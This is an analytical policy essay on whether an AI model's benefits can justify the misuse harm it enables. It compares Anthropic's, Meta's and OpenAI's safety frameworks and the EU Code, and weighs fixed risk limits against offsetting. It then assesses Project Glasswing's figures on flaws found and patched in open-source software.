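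A supporter of the offset claim can reply that benefits also reach non-users. People who never drive still depend on ambulances and deliveries, and people who never use a chatbot may one day take a medicine that researchers developed with one. If the benefits spread widely enough, nearly everyone can expect to gain from a release, including those it later harms. That seems plausible for medical research but less convincing for cheaper programming, where much of the gain may go to software companies and their customers, while a hospital with old computers bears most of the risk.

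Drug regulators sometimes count harm from misuse, including harm to people who were never patients. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Endo to withdraw its opioid painkiller Opana ER. Endo had earlier made the tablets harder to crush and snort, and some people who misused them had started injecting them instead, which helped spread HIV and hepatitis C. The FDA concluded that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, although it still relieved pain in patients who took it as directed. The case resembles AI misuse in that a safeguard moved misuse to a more dangerous form, and the regulator learned this only after people were using the product. Endo could stop selling the tablets, as an AI developer can withdraw a model from its own service, but a developer effectively cannot recall an open-weight model, because anyone with a computer can make perfect copies of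 it.

Drug companies also have to convince a regulator that their results are good enough, using trials that measure benefits and side effects in the same patients. AI developers who claim that a model's benefits offset its harms have mostly made that judgment themselves.

### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic includes the claim that benefits can offset harm in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it describes partly as a way to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

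Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The company dropped this language in February 2026. Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They still prefer the change to a promise the company would not keep, and they point out that the old policy already had an escape clause for cases where competitors took fewer precautions.

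Anthropic justified the change by pointing to another downside of holding back. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Avoiding this may be a real benefit of staying at the frontier, but only if the company is more careful than its rivals, and any of those rivals can believe the same about itself. Anthropic also concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

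Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of threat, it must first analyse "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". It then assesses the overall risk. After that, in what it calls the risk-benefit determination, it explains whether, and if so why, it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". This order is sensible because the company must describe the danger before arguing that it is worth accepting.

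The leftover risk is close to M with the safeguards already in place. The definition leaves open whether to subtract the harm that defenders avert, so Anthropic could count defensive use as either a reduction in risk or a benefit. Readers need to check that it hasn't counted it as both. They also need to check whether the benefits come from the model or from the company, since one of Anthropic's Risk Reports organised its discussion of benefits around those of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company, which are broader than the benefits of one model.

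The policy calls for an explanation but sets no standard of proof. Anthropic does not have to quantify the benefits or the risks, or show that the benefits exceed the risks by any particular margin. It also does not have to publish the determination before a launch. If it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but it does not have to discuss benefits at that point. Customers could therefore use a model for months before Anthropic publishes its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks.

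The policy has a larger gap for flaw-finding models. It covers catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic means the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival or the destabilisation of global systems. Every Risk Report must cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but need not cover cyberattacks. Williams and Freund noticed that version 3.0 had removed the old policy's references to cyber operations, and suggested that Anthropic might think them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic can add threats to the required list. But much of the harm in the debate about flaw-finding models is ordinary cybercrime, which the policy does not oblige Anthropic to weigh against a model's benefits.

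#### When the case rests on marginal risk

Anthropic has extra duties if it decides that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly because other developers' models would pose much of that risk anyway. The Risk Report must then also cover:

- how the capabilities and safeguards of Anthropic's models compare with those of relevant competitors;
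- how that comparison affected the risk assessment;
- any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for the company's mission, safety research and policy work;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the report.

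The additional scrutiny is reasonable, because an argument from marginal risk lets a company proceed while believing that the total danger is high. Anthropic has also committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it thinks the model adds little to existing risk. But whether the board must approve depends on a judgement about when the argument's role becomes major rather than partial, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has to approve the report in any case, also interprets the policy. Anthropic also does not commit to measuring benefits on the same marginal basis, although competitors' models would probably provide many of the same benefits.

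Outsiders have begun to check companies' claims about harm. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used a private version of the August report and other unpublished data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The policy's list of topics for outside reviewers focuses on risks and redactions. A reviewer may dispute any key claim in a Risk Report, which could include a claim about benefits, but nobody has to examine the benefits as closely as METR examined the risks from automated R&D.

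### Benefits in Meta's two frameworks

Meta gives benefits a narrower role because it also sets a risk limit. Its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) sorted models by how much they could contribute to a catastrophic attack. For models below the most dangerous level, Meta said it would "take into account both potential risks and benefits" when deciding how to develop and release them. But the instruction for the second-highest level was "Do not release", whatever the benefits, until the model's risk had been reduced to moderate. In practice, benefits could influence the public release only of models that Meta considered moderate in risk.

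Meta's launch announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, put more weight on the benefits. Meta wrote that the framework "takes into account the benefits of the technology we're developing", and argued that open-source AI gives people free access to expensive technology, increases competition and helps keep America ahead. These are arguments for open weights in general, and a reader cannot tell from them how much benefit a particular model must bring or how Meta would compare that benefit with the risk.

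Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the earlier document on 7 April 2026 and remains in force. It changed what happens at each level of risk.

| Risk level before safeguards | 2025 framework | Version 2, in force since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development until adequate safeguards exist | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels; deploy only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
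| High | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate (version 2: moderate or lower) | Release | Deploy |

Meta called its new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework is stricter in one respect, since a model now counts as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, whereas the older test for the top level was whether the scenario would be impossible without that model. But Meta also replaced the heading "Stop" at the critical level with "Develop with Mitigations".

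Version 2 no longer contains the 2025 sentence about weighing risks and benefits below the critical level, but benefits still appear in two places. Early in development, Meta records the "intended uses and anticipated benefits of the model" along with its expected capabilities and planned form of release, and uses this information to find comparable models. In a later section, Meta defends "considering both benefits and risks in making decisions" about development and deployment, and adds that thinking about benefits helps it choose safeguards that reduce serious risks without destroying the model's usefulness. This is a modest version of the offset claim, because benefits can affect which safeguards Meta chooses and how it releases a model whose risk is already low enough, but they cannot justify deploying one that remains high-risk after safeguards.

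Meta's framework deals with defensive hardening separately from these benefits, so the two are easier to tell apart than in Anthropic's policy. When a model reaches the framework's threshold for cyber capabilities, Meta says it will study how much the model helps attackers and defenders, and consider giving defenders such as major software providers access that others don't get. Both steps concern M and D.

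One of Meta's launch decisions shows how little a model's benefits need to matter under this system. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged that deploying Muse Spark in the Meta AI assistant presented "acceptable levels of residual risks", which is a claim that risk stays under a limit. Whether someone thinks the model is nearly useless or extremely useful, they would have to check the risk estimate to know if that claim is right.

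### What a developer who makes the claim has to show

A developer who argues that a model's benefits justify the remaining harm is conceding that it expects the release to do some harm overall, even after counting the attacks that defenders stop. It owes the public an estimate of that harm as well as an account of the benefits, especially when many of the people at risk will never be its customers.

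Benefits and harms are both hard to estimate. Meta calls measuring benefits an "imperfect science" because benefits and risks appear gradually and at different times, and because many of them, such as the value of a scientific discovery, are hard to measure. Even when someone can put a dollar value on a benefit, people may disagree about how much it matters to society. These are fair points, but a developer that says benefits are too uncertain to estimate will have trouble showing that they are larger than the harm.

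Exact figures are often unnecessary, because a developer can work out how large the harm would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that a general release would bring benefits worth 50 units and cause 10 units of ordinary harm, mostly fraud. It would also add some chance of a disaster that would cause 10,000 units of harm. The remaining 40 units of benefit would justify an added chance of disaster of up to 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. The developer then needs evidence that the true chance is below that figure. If the benefits turn out to be worth only 25 units, the acceptable chance falls to 0.15%. A developer who cannot tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 1% has not shown in either case that the benefits outweigh the harm, and listing more useful applications will not help unless they add a great deal to the total benefit.

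The estimates of benefit and harm must also describe the same release. A developer cannot compare the benefits of giving everyone access with the harm expected from a few hundred vetted users, or compare a model's total benefits with only the harm it adds beyond what rivals' models already cause. Both estimates must also cover the same period. A company can measure its customers' savings within months of a general release, while a criminal may need a year to build a business around the same model.

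## The view that benefits cannot excuse harm above a fixed limit

Some people refuse to weigh benefits against harm once the possible harm is serious enough. They want a developer to show first that the risk left after safeguards and defensive use is below a fixed limit. The developer may consider benefits only when choosing among releases that pass this test. Meta already has a similar rule for models that remain high-risk after safeguards.

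Older industries often state such limits in numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two figures, operators must make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which takes the cost of further protection into account. Above the upper figure, neither that cost nor the plant's benefits can justify the risk, so an operator whose plant has a risk of 1 in 5,000 can't keep it open because of the number of homes it supplies.

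Supporters of limits have to explain why a useful model may cause 5 units of harm but never 6. They can admit that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit. A driver doing 80 might show that the journey was worth the danger, but if every driver could make that argument, most would judge their own journeys generously. A developer judging its own model is also tempted to be generous, and it has far more money at stake.

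With a fixed limit, the developer also doesn't have to estimate the benefits (B). Ziosi and colleagues note that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is great or when nobody can quantify the harms. The developer still has to estimate the added misuse harm (M) and the prevented harm (D), which is difficult. Most AI companies avoid part of that difficulty by using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A threshold is easier to test than a risk, but it can leave out things that affect the risk, such as who wants to attack and how well their targets are defended.

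### What counts towards a limit

If L is the highest residual harm a rule allows, a release complies when its residual harm, M − D, is at most L. The other benefits, B, do not affect whether it complies. If M = 100, D = 40 and L = 50, the residual harm is 60, so the rule forbids the release whether B is 50 or 5,000. The release would comply if defenders averted 10 more units of harm.

A developer in this position gains by presenting a benefit as hardening. Suppose the model also saves security teams routine patching work worth 10 units, but they would have installed the patches just as quickly without it. This prevents no additional attacks, so the saving belongs in B. If the developer counts it in D instead, the residual harm appears to fall to 50 and the release passes, although just as many attacks succeed.

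The offset claim creates no such incentive to relabel benefits as hardening. Its condition, B > M − D, is equivalent to B + D > M, so moving 10 units from B to D doesn't affect whether a release meets it. Relabelling helps only under a fixed limit, and mainly when a release is slightly over it, so outsiders should check claims about hardening most carefully in those cases.

Many published limits concern catastrophes, so only protection against catastrophes can offset the risk they restrict. Suppose a rule allows a release to raise the chance of a cyberattack that disables a national electricity grid by at most 0.1 percentage points. Misuse of the model would add 0.3 points, and patches to the grid's control software would remove 0.1, leaving a net increase of 0.2. Even if the model also helped 10,000 online shops fix their websites, the release would still break the rule, because those fixes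 prevent other crimes but don't protect the grid.

A stricter rule could limit only the harm the model causes (M) and give credit only for safeguards on the model. Relabelling other benefits as hardening would then be pointless, but the rule would sometimes block a release that makes people safer. If M is 100 units and hardening prevents 120 units of harm (D), the release lowers harm by 20 units but still exceeds a limit of 50 on M. It is probably better to count hardening but require details, such as which attack a patch stops and whether the people at risk have installed it.

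### Consent and compensation

The moral argument for limits begins with the people harmed, who have usually not agreed to the harm, are seldom compensated, and may get little from the model. In *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes two ways of weighing risks. Conventional risk analysis compares the total benefits to everyone with the total risks to everyone. Ethics committees in medical research traditionally apply a stricter test, asking whether the benefits to each participant outweigh the risks to that participant. The offset claim relies on totals, so it can be used to justify a release that helps some people while harming others.

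Economists call a similar comparison of totals the Kaldor–Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, even if they pay nothing. Suppose a release is worth $100 to each of a million customers, while fraudsters use the model to steal $20,000 from each of 1,000 people. The customers gain $100 million and the victims lose $20 million, so the release passes.

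If each customer paid $20 into a fund, the victims would get all their money back and each customer would still be $80 better off. Few people would then have much reason to object. Without the fund, each customer keeps the full $100 and each victim is $20,000 poorer. Both arrangements pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, so someone who cares about the victims may find the test inadequate.

A fund of this kind could work for fraud, since it could pay victims without tracing which model the thief used. It could not work for a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A fund cannot compensate people who have died, and few companies could pay for damage that large. The case for a fixed limit is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary crime,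 where compensation might remove most of the objection.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson starts from the presumption that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but he accepts that an absolute right would make social life impossible. He would allow the exposure if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition, because most people both impose the risk and benefit from the roads. A clinic that suffers more attacks after a model's release, and gets no help from the model, has a good complaint under Hansson's criterion even if total harm is low.

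The clinic's complaint also applies to hardening. Suppose a release cuts banks' expected losses by 50 units and raises small clinics' losses by 40. Total harm falls by 10, so the strong hardening claim is true and the release satisfies any limit on the total, but the clinics are still worse off. Ziosi and colleagues mention that traditional risk management sometimes accepts such trades under the principle "globally at least equivalent", which allows a new risk if someone has reduced other risks by at least as much. To protect the clinics, a rule would have to limit the risk to them separately or require the developer to help them first.

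One reply to the argument from consent is that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. A patient who dies waiting for a medicine that a model would have helped discover had no say in the developer's decision to wait. Many people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to rescue them from an old one, and on that view the fraud victim has the stronger complaint. People who judge actions only by their consequences will disagree. A limit on residual harm accounts for some of the harm from delay, since D includes attacks that the model would have stopped, but it leaves out the harm from the medicine arriving late.

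Another reply is that people set limits with benefits in mind. Aviation regulators allow one failure in a billion flight hours because a limit of zero would ground every plane. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" in developing its standards. This is a fair point, but it still matters who does the weighing and when. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every company before any of them has a particular aircraft to sell. AI developers mostly write their own limits and can change them later.

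### OpenAI's list of what counts

OpenAI states its limit in words. In its framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, makes this judgement from:

- the model's level of capability;
- the ways in which it could lead to severe harm;
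- the safeguards and how well they work;
- the baseline risk from other companies' models.

Benefits are not on this list. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, however, and can reject the group's recommendation.

Outside defences are not on the list either, but they can affect the analysis of how harm could happen. OpenAI worries that High cyber capability "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance". If defenders have become much faster at patching, the group could reasonably judge the same capability less dangerous. OpenAI also includes contributions to "tools for cyberdefense" in its guidelines for models at this level, but the same guidelines require safeguards against misuse. In OpenAI's examples, such safeguards might prevent malicious users from getting the model's help, catch them in time through monitoring, or limit access to trustworthy people. None of these depends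 on the victims being harder to attack. On the most natural reading, hardening can affect how much protection a model needs but cannot replace protection on the model itself.

OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. This exception is based on marginal risk and, again, does not take the model's benefits into account.

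The word "sufficiently" is open to wide interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, criticises the safeguard sections for generally not specifying the level of assurance OpenAI needs, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two careful people could agree on all the evidence about a model and still disagree about whether a 0.1% chance of severe harm is small enough.

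In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the framework to Astra, a model near the framework's highest level of risk, "Critical". For cyber capabilities at that level, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls, but continued other work on the model.

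OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and released it two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). The framework permits the release of a Critical model once its safeguards are adequate. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed the halt rule in August. The company had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so the rule may not strictly have applied. It also listed its new controls without stating the standard they had to meet, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a partial pause was enough.

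### The EU Code and the industry's cyber thresholds

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to develop, sell or use a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". That condition makes no exception for very useful models. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An installed software patch can reduce both, and the Code includes the balance between offence and defence among the factors that can contribute to systemic risk. Defences outside the model can therefore count when a signatory judges whether a risk is acceptable. Benefits such as cheaper programming, which change neither the probability nor the severity of harm, have no obvious place in that judgement.

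The Code is less rigid than an aviation limit because signatories write their own criteria for what is acceptable, but they must add a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that miss what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. A margin also makes it harder to rely on speculative hardening. If M = 100 and L = 50 as before, and D could be anywhere from 20 to 60, a developer who assumes 60 gets a residual harm of 40 and passes, while one who allows for the uncertainty by assuming 20 gets 80 and fails. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out.

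OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and a California law. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The AI industry's own guidance gives defenders a more prominent role. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) on how companies decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold and which safeguards are enough. The Forum writes that, in this process, companies "must also weigh and consider defender benefits that their models provide". It also counts some measures outside the model as safeguards, including support for defensive systems and research.

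"Defender benefits" is an ambiguous phrase in a judgement about risk. It could mean attacks that fail because of the model, or time the model saves security staff. A company that counts both when deciding whether a model is safe enough has included part of B in a calculation that should contain only M and D. It may do this without intending to mislead, because both are benefits to defenders.

Some companies' thresholds also depend on how good defenders are. The next table summarises four that the Forum listed as of January 2026. The last column is an interpretation of their wording.

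| Company | Cyber threshold, in brief | Could better defences keep a model below it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | Only if few such flaws are left |
| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Yes, because expected harm falls |
| Meta (one of three) | Finds and reliably exploits critical flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them | Yes, if defenders become fast enough |
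| OpenAI (High) | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Perhaps for whole operations, if typical targets become harder |

Under Meta's wording, an unchanged model could drop below the threshold because defenders got faster. That is sensible, since the danger would be lower. But a developer who overestimates how quickly people patch could conclude that its model needs no extra safeguards. Meta has since replaced the framework that contained this threshold.

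### Anthropic's move from a limit to a recommendation

Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its RSP, in force from May 2025, to bring the risk from its models to acceptable levels. When a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to apply the matching safeguards. If it could not do so immediately, it would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it could not secure them.

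Anthropic considered outside defences when it set thresholds for stronger safeguards. It required them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, partly because it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". It set no such threshold for cyberattacks. It suggested that by the time models had the relevant abilities, evidence might show that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar abilities.

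The promise depended partly on what competitors did. In a footnote to the old policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures and posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. In version 3.4, Anthropic describes the old commitment as one made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which fits the old policy's main text better than its footnote.

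Version 3.0, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that could replace or greatly accelerate large teams of top researchers. In version 3.4, Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security good enough to stop most states from stealing the weights. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally". Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models and safeguards, and publish the results.

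Its reason is that a limit on one company may not lower the total risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that two developers each face 1,000 attempts at misuse a year. The careful one blocks 90% and its rival blocks 50%, so a total of 600 attempts succeed. If the careful developer withdraws its model and all its misusers switch to the rival, 1,000 attempts succeed. If only 200 of those attempts move to the rival, the total stays at 600, and if fewer do, withdrawal reduces harm. The argument therefore depends on how easily misusers can find a substitute, and it is weakest for a developer whose model is far ahead of the others.

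Anthropic accepts that last point. It promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary. In other cases, including when it cannot tell what its competitors are doing, it has no obligation to delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

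Williams and Freund think the change gives up a valuable signal. A company that paused would show credibly that it took the danger seriously, which might push governments to act. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending deployment would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adopting Anthropic's new reports, and that people who thought the old promise was binding will trust new promises less.

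Arguably, the old limit also encouraged bad reporting. Crossing a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, so it had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Williams and Freund add that relying on the footnote would have given Anthropic a reason to call its marginal risk small even when it was not. These incentives resemble the incentive to relabel benefits as hardening, and any company that enforces a limit on itself will face them.

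Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, because a limit on every developer would remove the competitive reason for breaking it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, does not think sufficient regulation is likely. Anthropic says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

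## Whether hardening outpaces misuse

A developer who counts prevented harm (D) towards a risk limit, or subtracts it before weighing a release's benefits, needs a rough estimate of how many attacks fail because defenders have the model. Project Glasswing offers the best evidence so far, because it has run since April 2026 and Anthropic regularly publishes results. However, most of those results are counts of flaws or patches rather than of attacks prevented.

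### What would count as evidence

The relevant outcome is the number of successful attacks, or the losses from them, among the people a release puts at risk. Anyone making a claim about it has to specify a period, because a release could increase attacks for a year and reduce them afterwards. They also have to specify what the release is being compared with, because a general release might lead to fewer attacks than no release but more than a restricted one.

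If attacks are rising for other reasons, comparing their number before and after a release can hide the benefit of hardening, so a comparison group is needed. In an invented example, 1,000 hospitals bought software from suppliers that used a new model to find and fix flaws. These hospitals suffered 20 break-ins in the six months before the release and 26 in the six months after it. Over the same periods, break-ins at 1,000 similar hospitals with other suppliers rose from 20 to 32. If the two groups would otherwise have fared alike, the patches prevented about 6 break-ins.

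That comparison estimates D, but it can't show whether the release lowered harm overall. Criminals who misuse the model can attack both groups, so misuse raises both totals and largely cancels out when a researcher subtracts one from the other. Suppose each group would have had 22 break-ins without the release. The release then led to 58 break-ins in total instead of 44, even though the patches worked, so the weak hardening claim is true and the strong one is false.

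The weak claim would be hard to defend if organisations that installed the patches had as many break-ins as similar ones that didn't, over a period long enough for the patches to matter. The strong claim would be false if attacks that depended on the model did more harm than its patches prevented. Hardening would not justify moving from restricted to general release if misuse grew and break-ins hardly fell among defenders who first gained access through the general release. A rise in attacks would not by itself refute any of these claims, because attacks might have risen faster without the model.

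Serious break-ins are also too rare for small comparisons to be useful. If 2% of organisations suffer one in six months and hardening cuts that to 1.5%, we would expect 3 break-ins among 200 hardened organisations and 4 among 200 others. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 11,000 organisations in each group. Glasswing has too few partners for this, but enough customers run the partners' software.

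### How far Glasswing's results reach

Most available evidence is less direct than a count of break-ins, and the table orders it from least to most direct. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports the benchmark score. The counts from candidates to fixes are as of 2 November and come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of its own scanning of open-source software.

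| Evidence | Latest public figure | Why the next step may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Models find over 85% of the flaws in CyberGym | Test programs contain flaws that someone already knows about |
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | Some are not real, and some are repeats |
| Confirmed flaws | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | Reports wait in a queue |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Maintainers may lack time or disagree that the flaw matters |
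| Fixes released | 629 | Users have to install them |
| Fixes installed | No figure | Attackers may not have wanted the flaw, or may use another |
| Attacks prevented | One attempted fraud, no overall count | Misuse may add more attacks than defenders stop |
| Change in total harm | No figure | |

#### Finding and confirming flaws

There is strong evidence that models have become good at finding flaws. At the start of 2025, language models found under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark. The UK government's AI Security Institute later reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. This second result measures attack skill, so it is as relevant to misuse (M) as to hardening (D).

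Glasswing's partners have found far more flaws than Anthropic's own scanning has. In its May update, Anthropic said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in roughly a month. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on a partner could, in most cases, affect more than 100 million people.

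By October the count was much larger. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's open-source scanning had added another 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total had so far received a critical or high rating. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. That may be right, but partners with impressive results may have been the most willing to answer. The survey figure also comes without a count of how many flaws the partners fixed.

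Epoch AI counted new entries in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of disclosed security flaws. In June 2026, 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, reported over 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as in any month before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, but greater interest in looking for bugs may explain some too.

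For open-source software, outsiders can see more of what happens after a model reports a flaw. The security firms that Anthropic hired confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the firms had reviewed only about 17% of all candidates, so the rate may not apply to the rest. A confirmed flaw may also matter little, since the 94.2% includes bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code.

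Severity ratings have been less reliable. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude put 91.5% of flaws in the top two severity categories, while maintainers put 51.3% there. These results are worse than the 89% exact agreement that Anthropic reported for 198 early findings. The discrepancies matter because maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first.

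Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the very widely used data transfer program curl, had a worse experience. He received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Serious flaws may be unusually hard to find in curl because it has had years of careful security work. Still, checking 34 reports to confirm six minor bugs takes time that a maintainer could have spent on other security work, and a full estimate of D would subtract that lost time.

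#### Writing fixes

Maintainers have patched a larger share of the flaws Anthropic has reported than they had in May, but the backlog is growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), written for a security mailing list, recorded the first figures in May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 (6%). By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629 (12%). At the average pace between those dates, patching the other 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more. This overstates the remaining work, because some of those flaws will not need a patch.

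In May Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks on average to patch. Maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported. The average leaves out the 455 flaws not yet patched, some of which would take much longer, so two weeks is probably too low an estimate for the whole group. Anthropic also gave reasons to expect improvement, noting that many reports were recent and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

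Critics have read the same dashboard as evidence of failure. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the company, which sells vulnerability data, counts 217 fixes and compares them with all 37,966 candidate findings. Anthropic counts 629 fixes, and Cornelißen traced the difference to which flaws each count covers. Garrity used only those marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while Anthropic's figure covers every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix. Maintainers can't be expected to fix findings they haven't received, so the 12% of reported flaws fixed is a fairer measure of their progress than 0.6% of all candidates, although it is still low.

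Garrity's argument about the burden on maintainers is stronger. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and in October it launched a free scanner that sends unreviewed results to open-source projects that opt in. Some projects had already asked for everything the model found. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly, without an independent check. It had originally counted more reports, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated its other findings. Maintainers had presumably spent time on some of these duplicates.

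In Anthropic's ledger, "duplicate" means that two of Anthropic's own findings describe the same bug, while findings that repeat a publicly known problem are marked "withdrawn". The growing number of duplicates therefore doesn't support Garrity's interpretation that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while they wait. The distinction matters for D because if outsiders often found the same flaws independently, attackers could probably find them too, and each early patch would be worth more.

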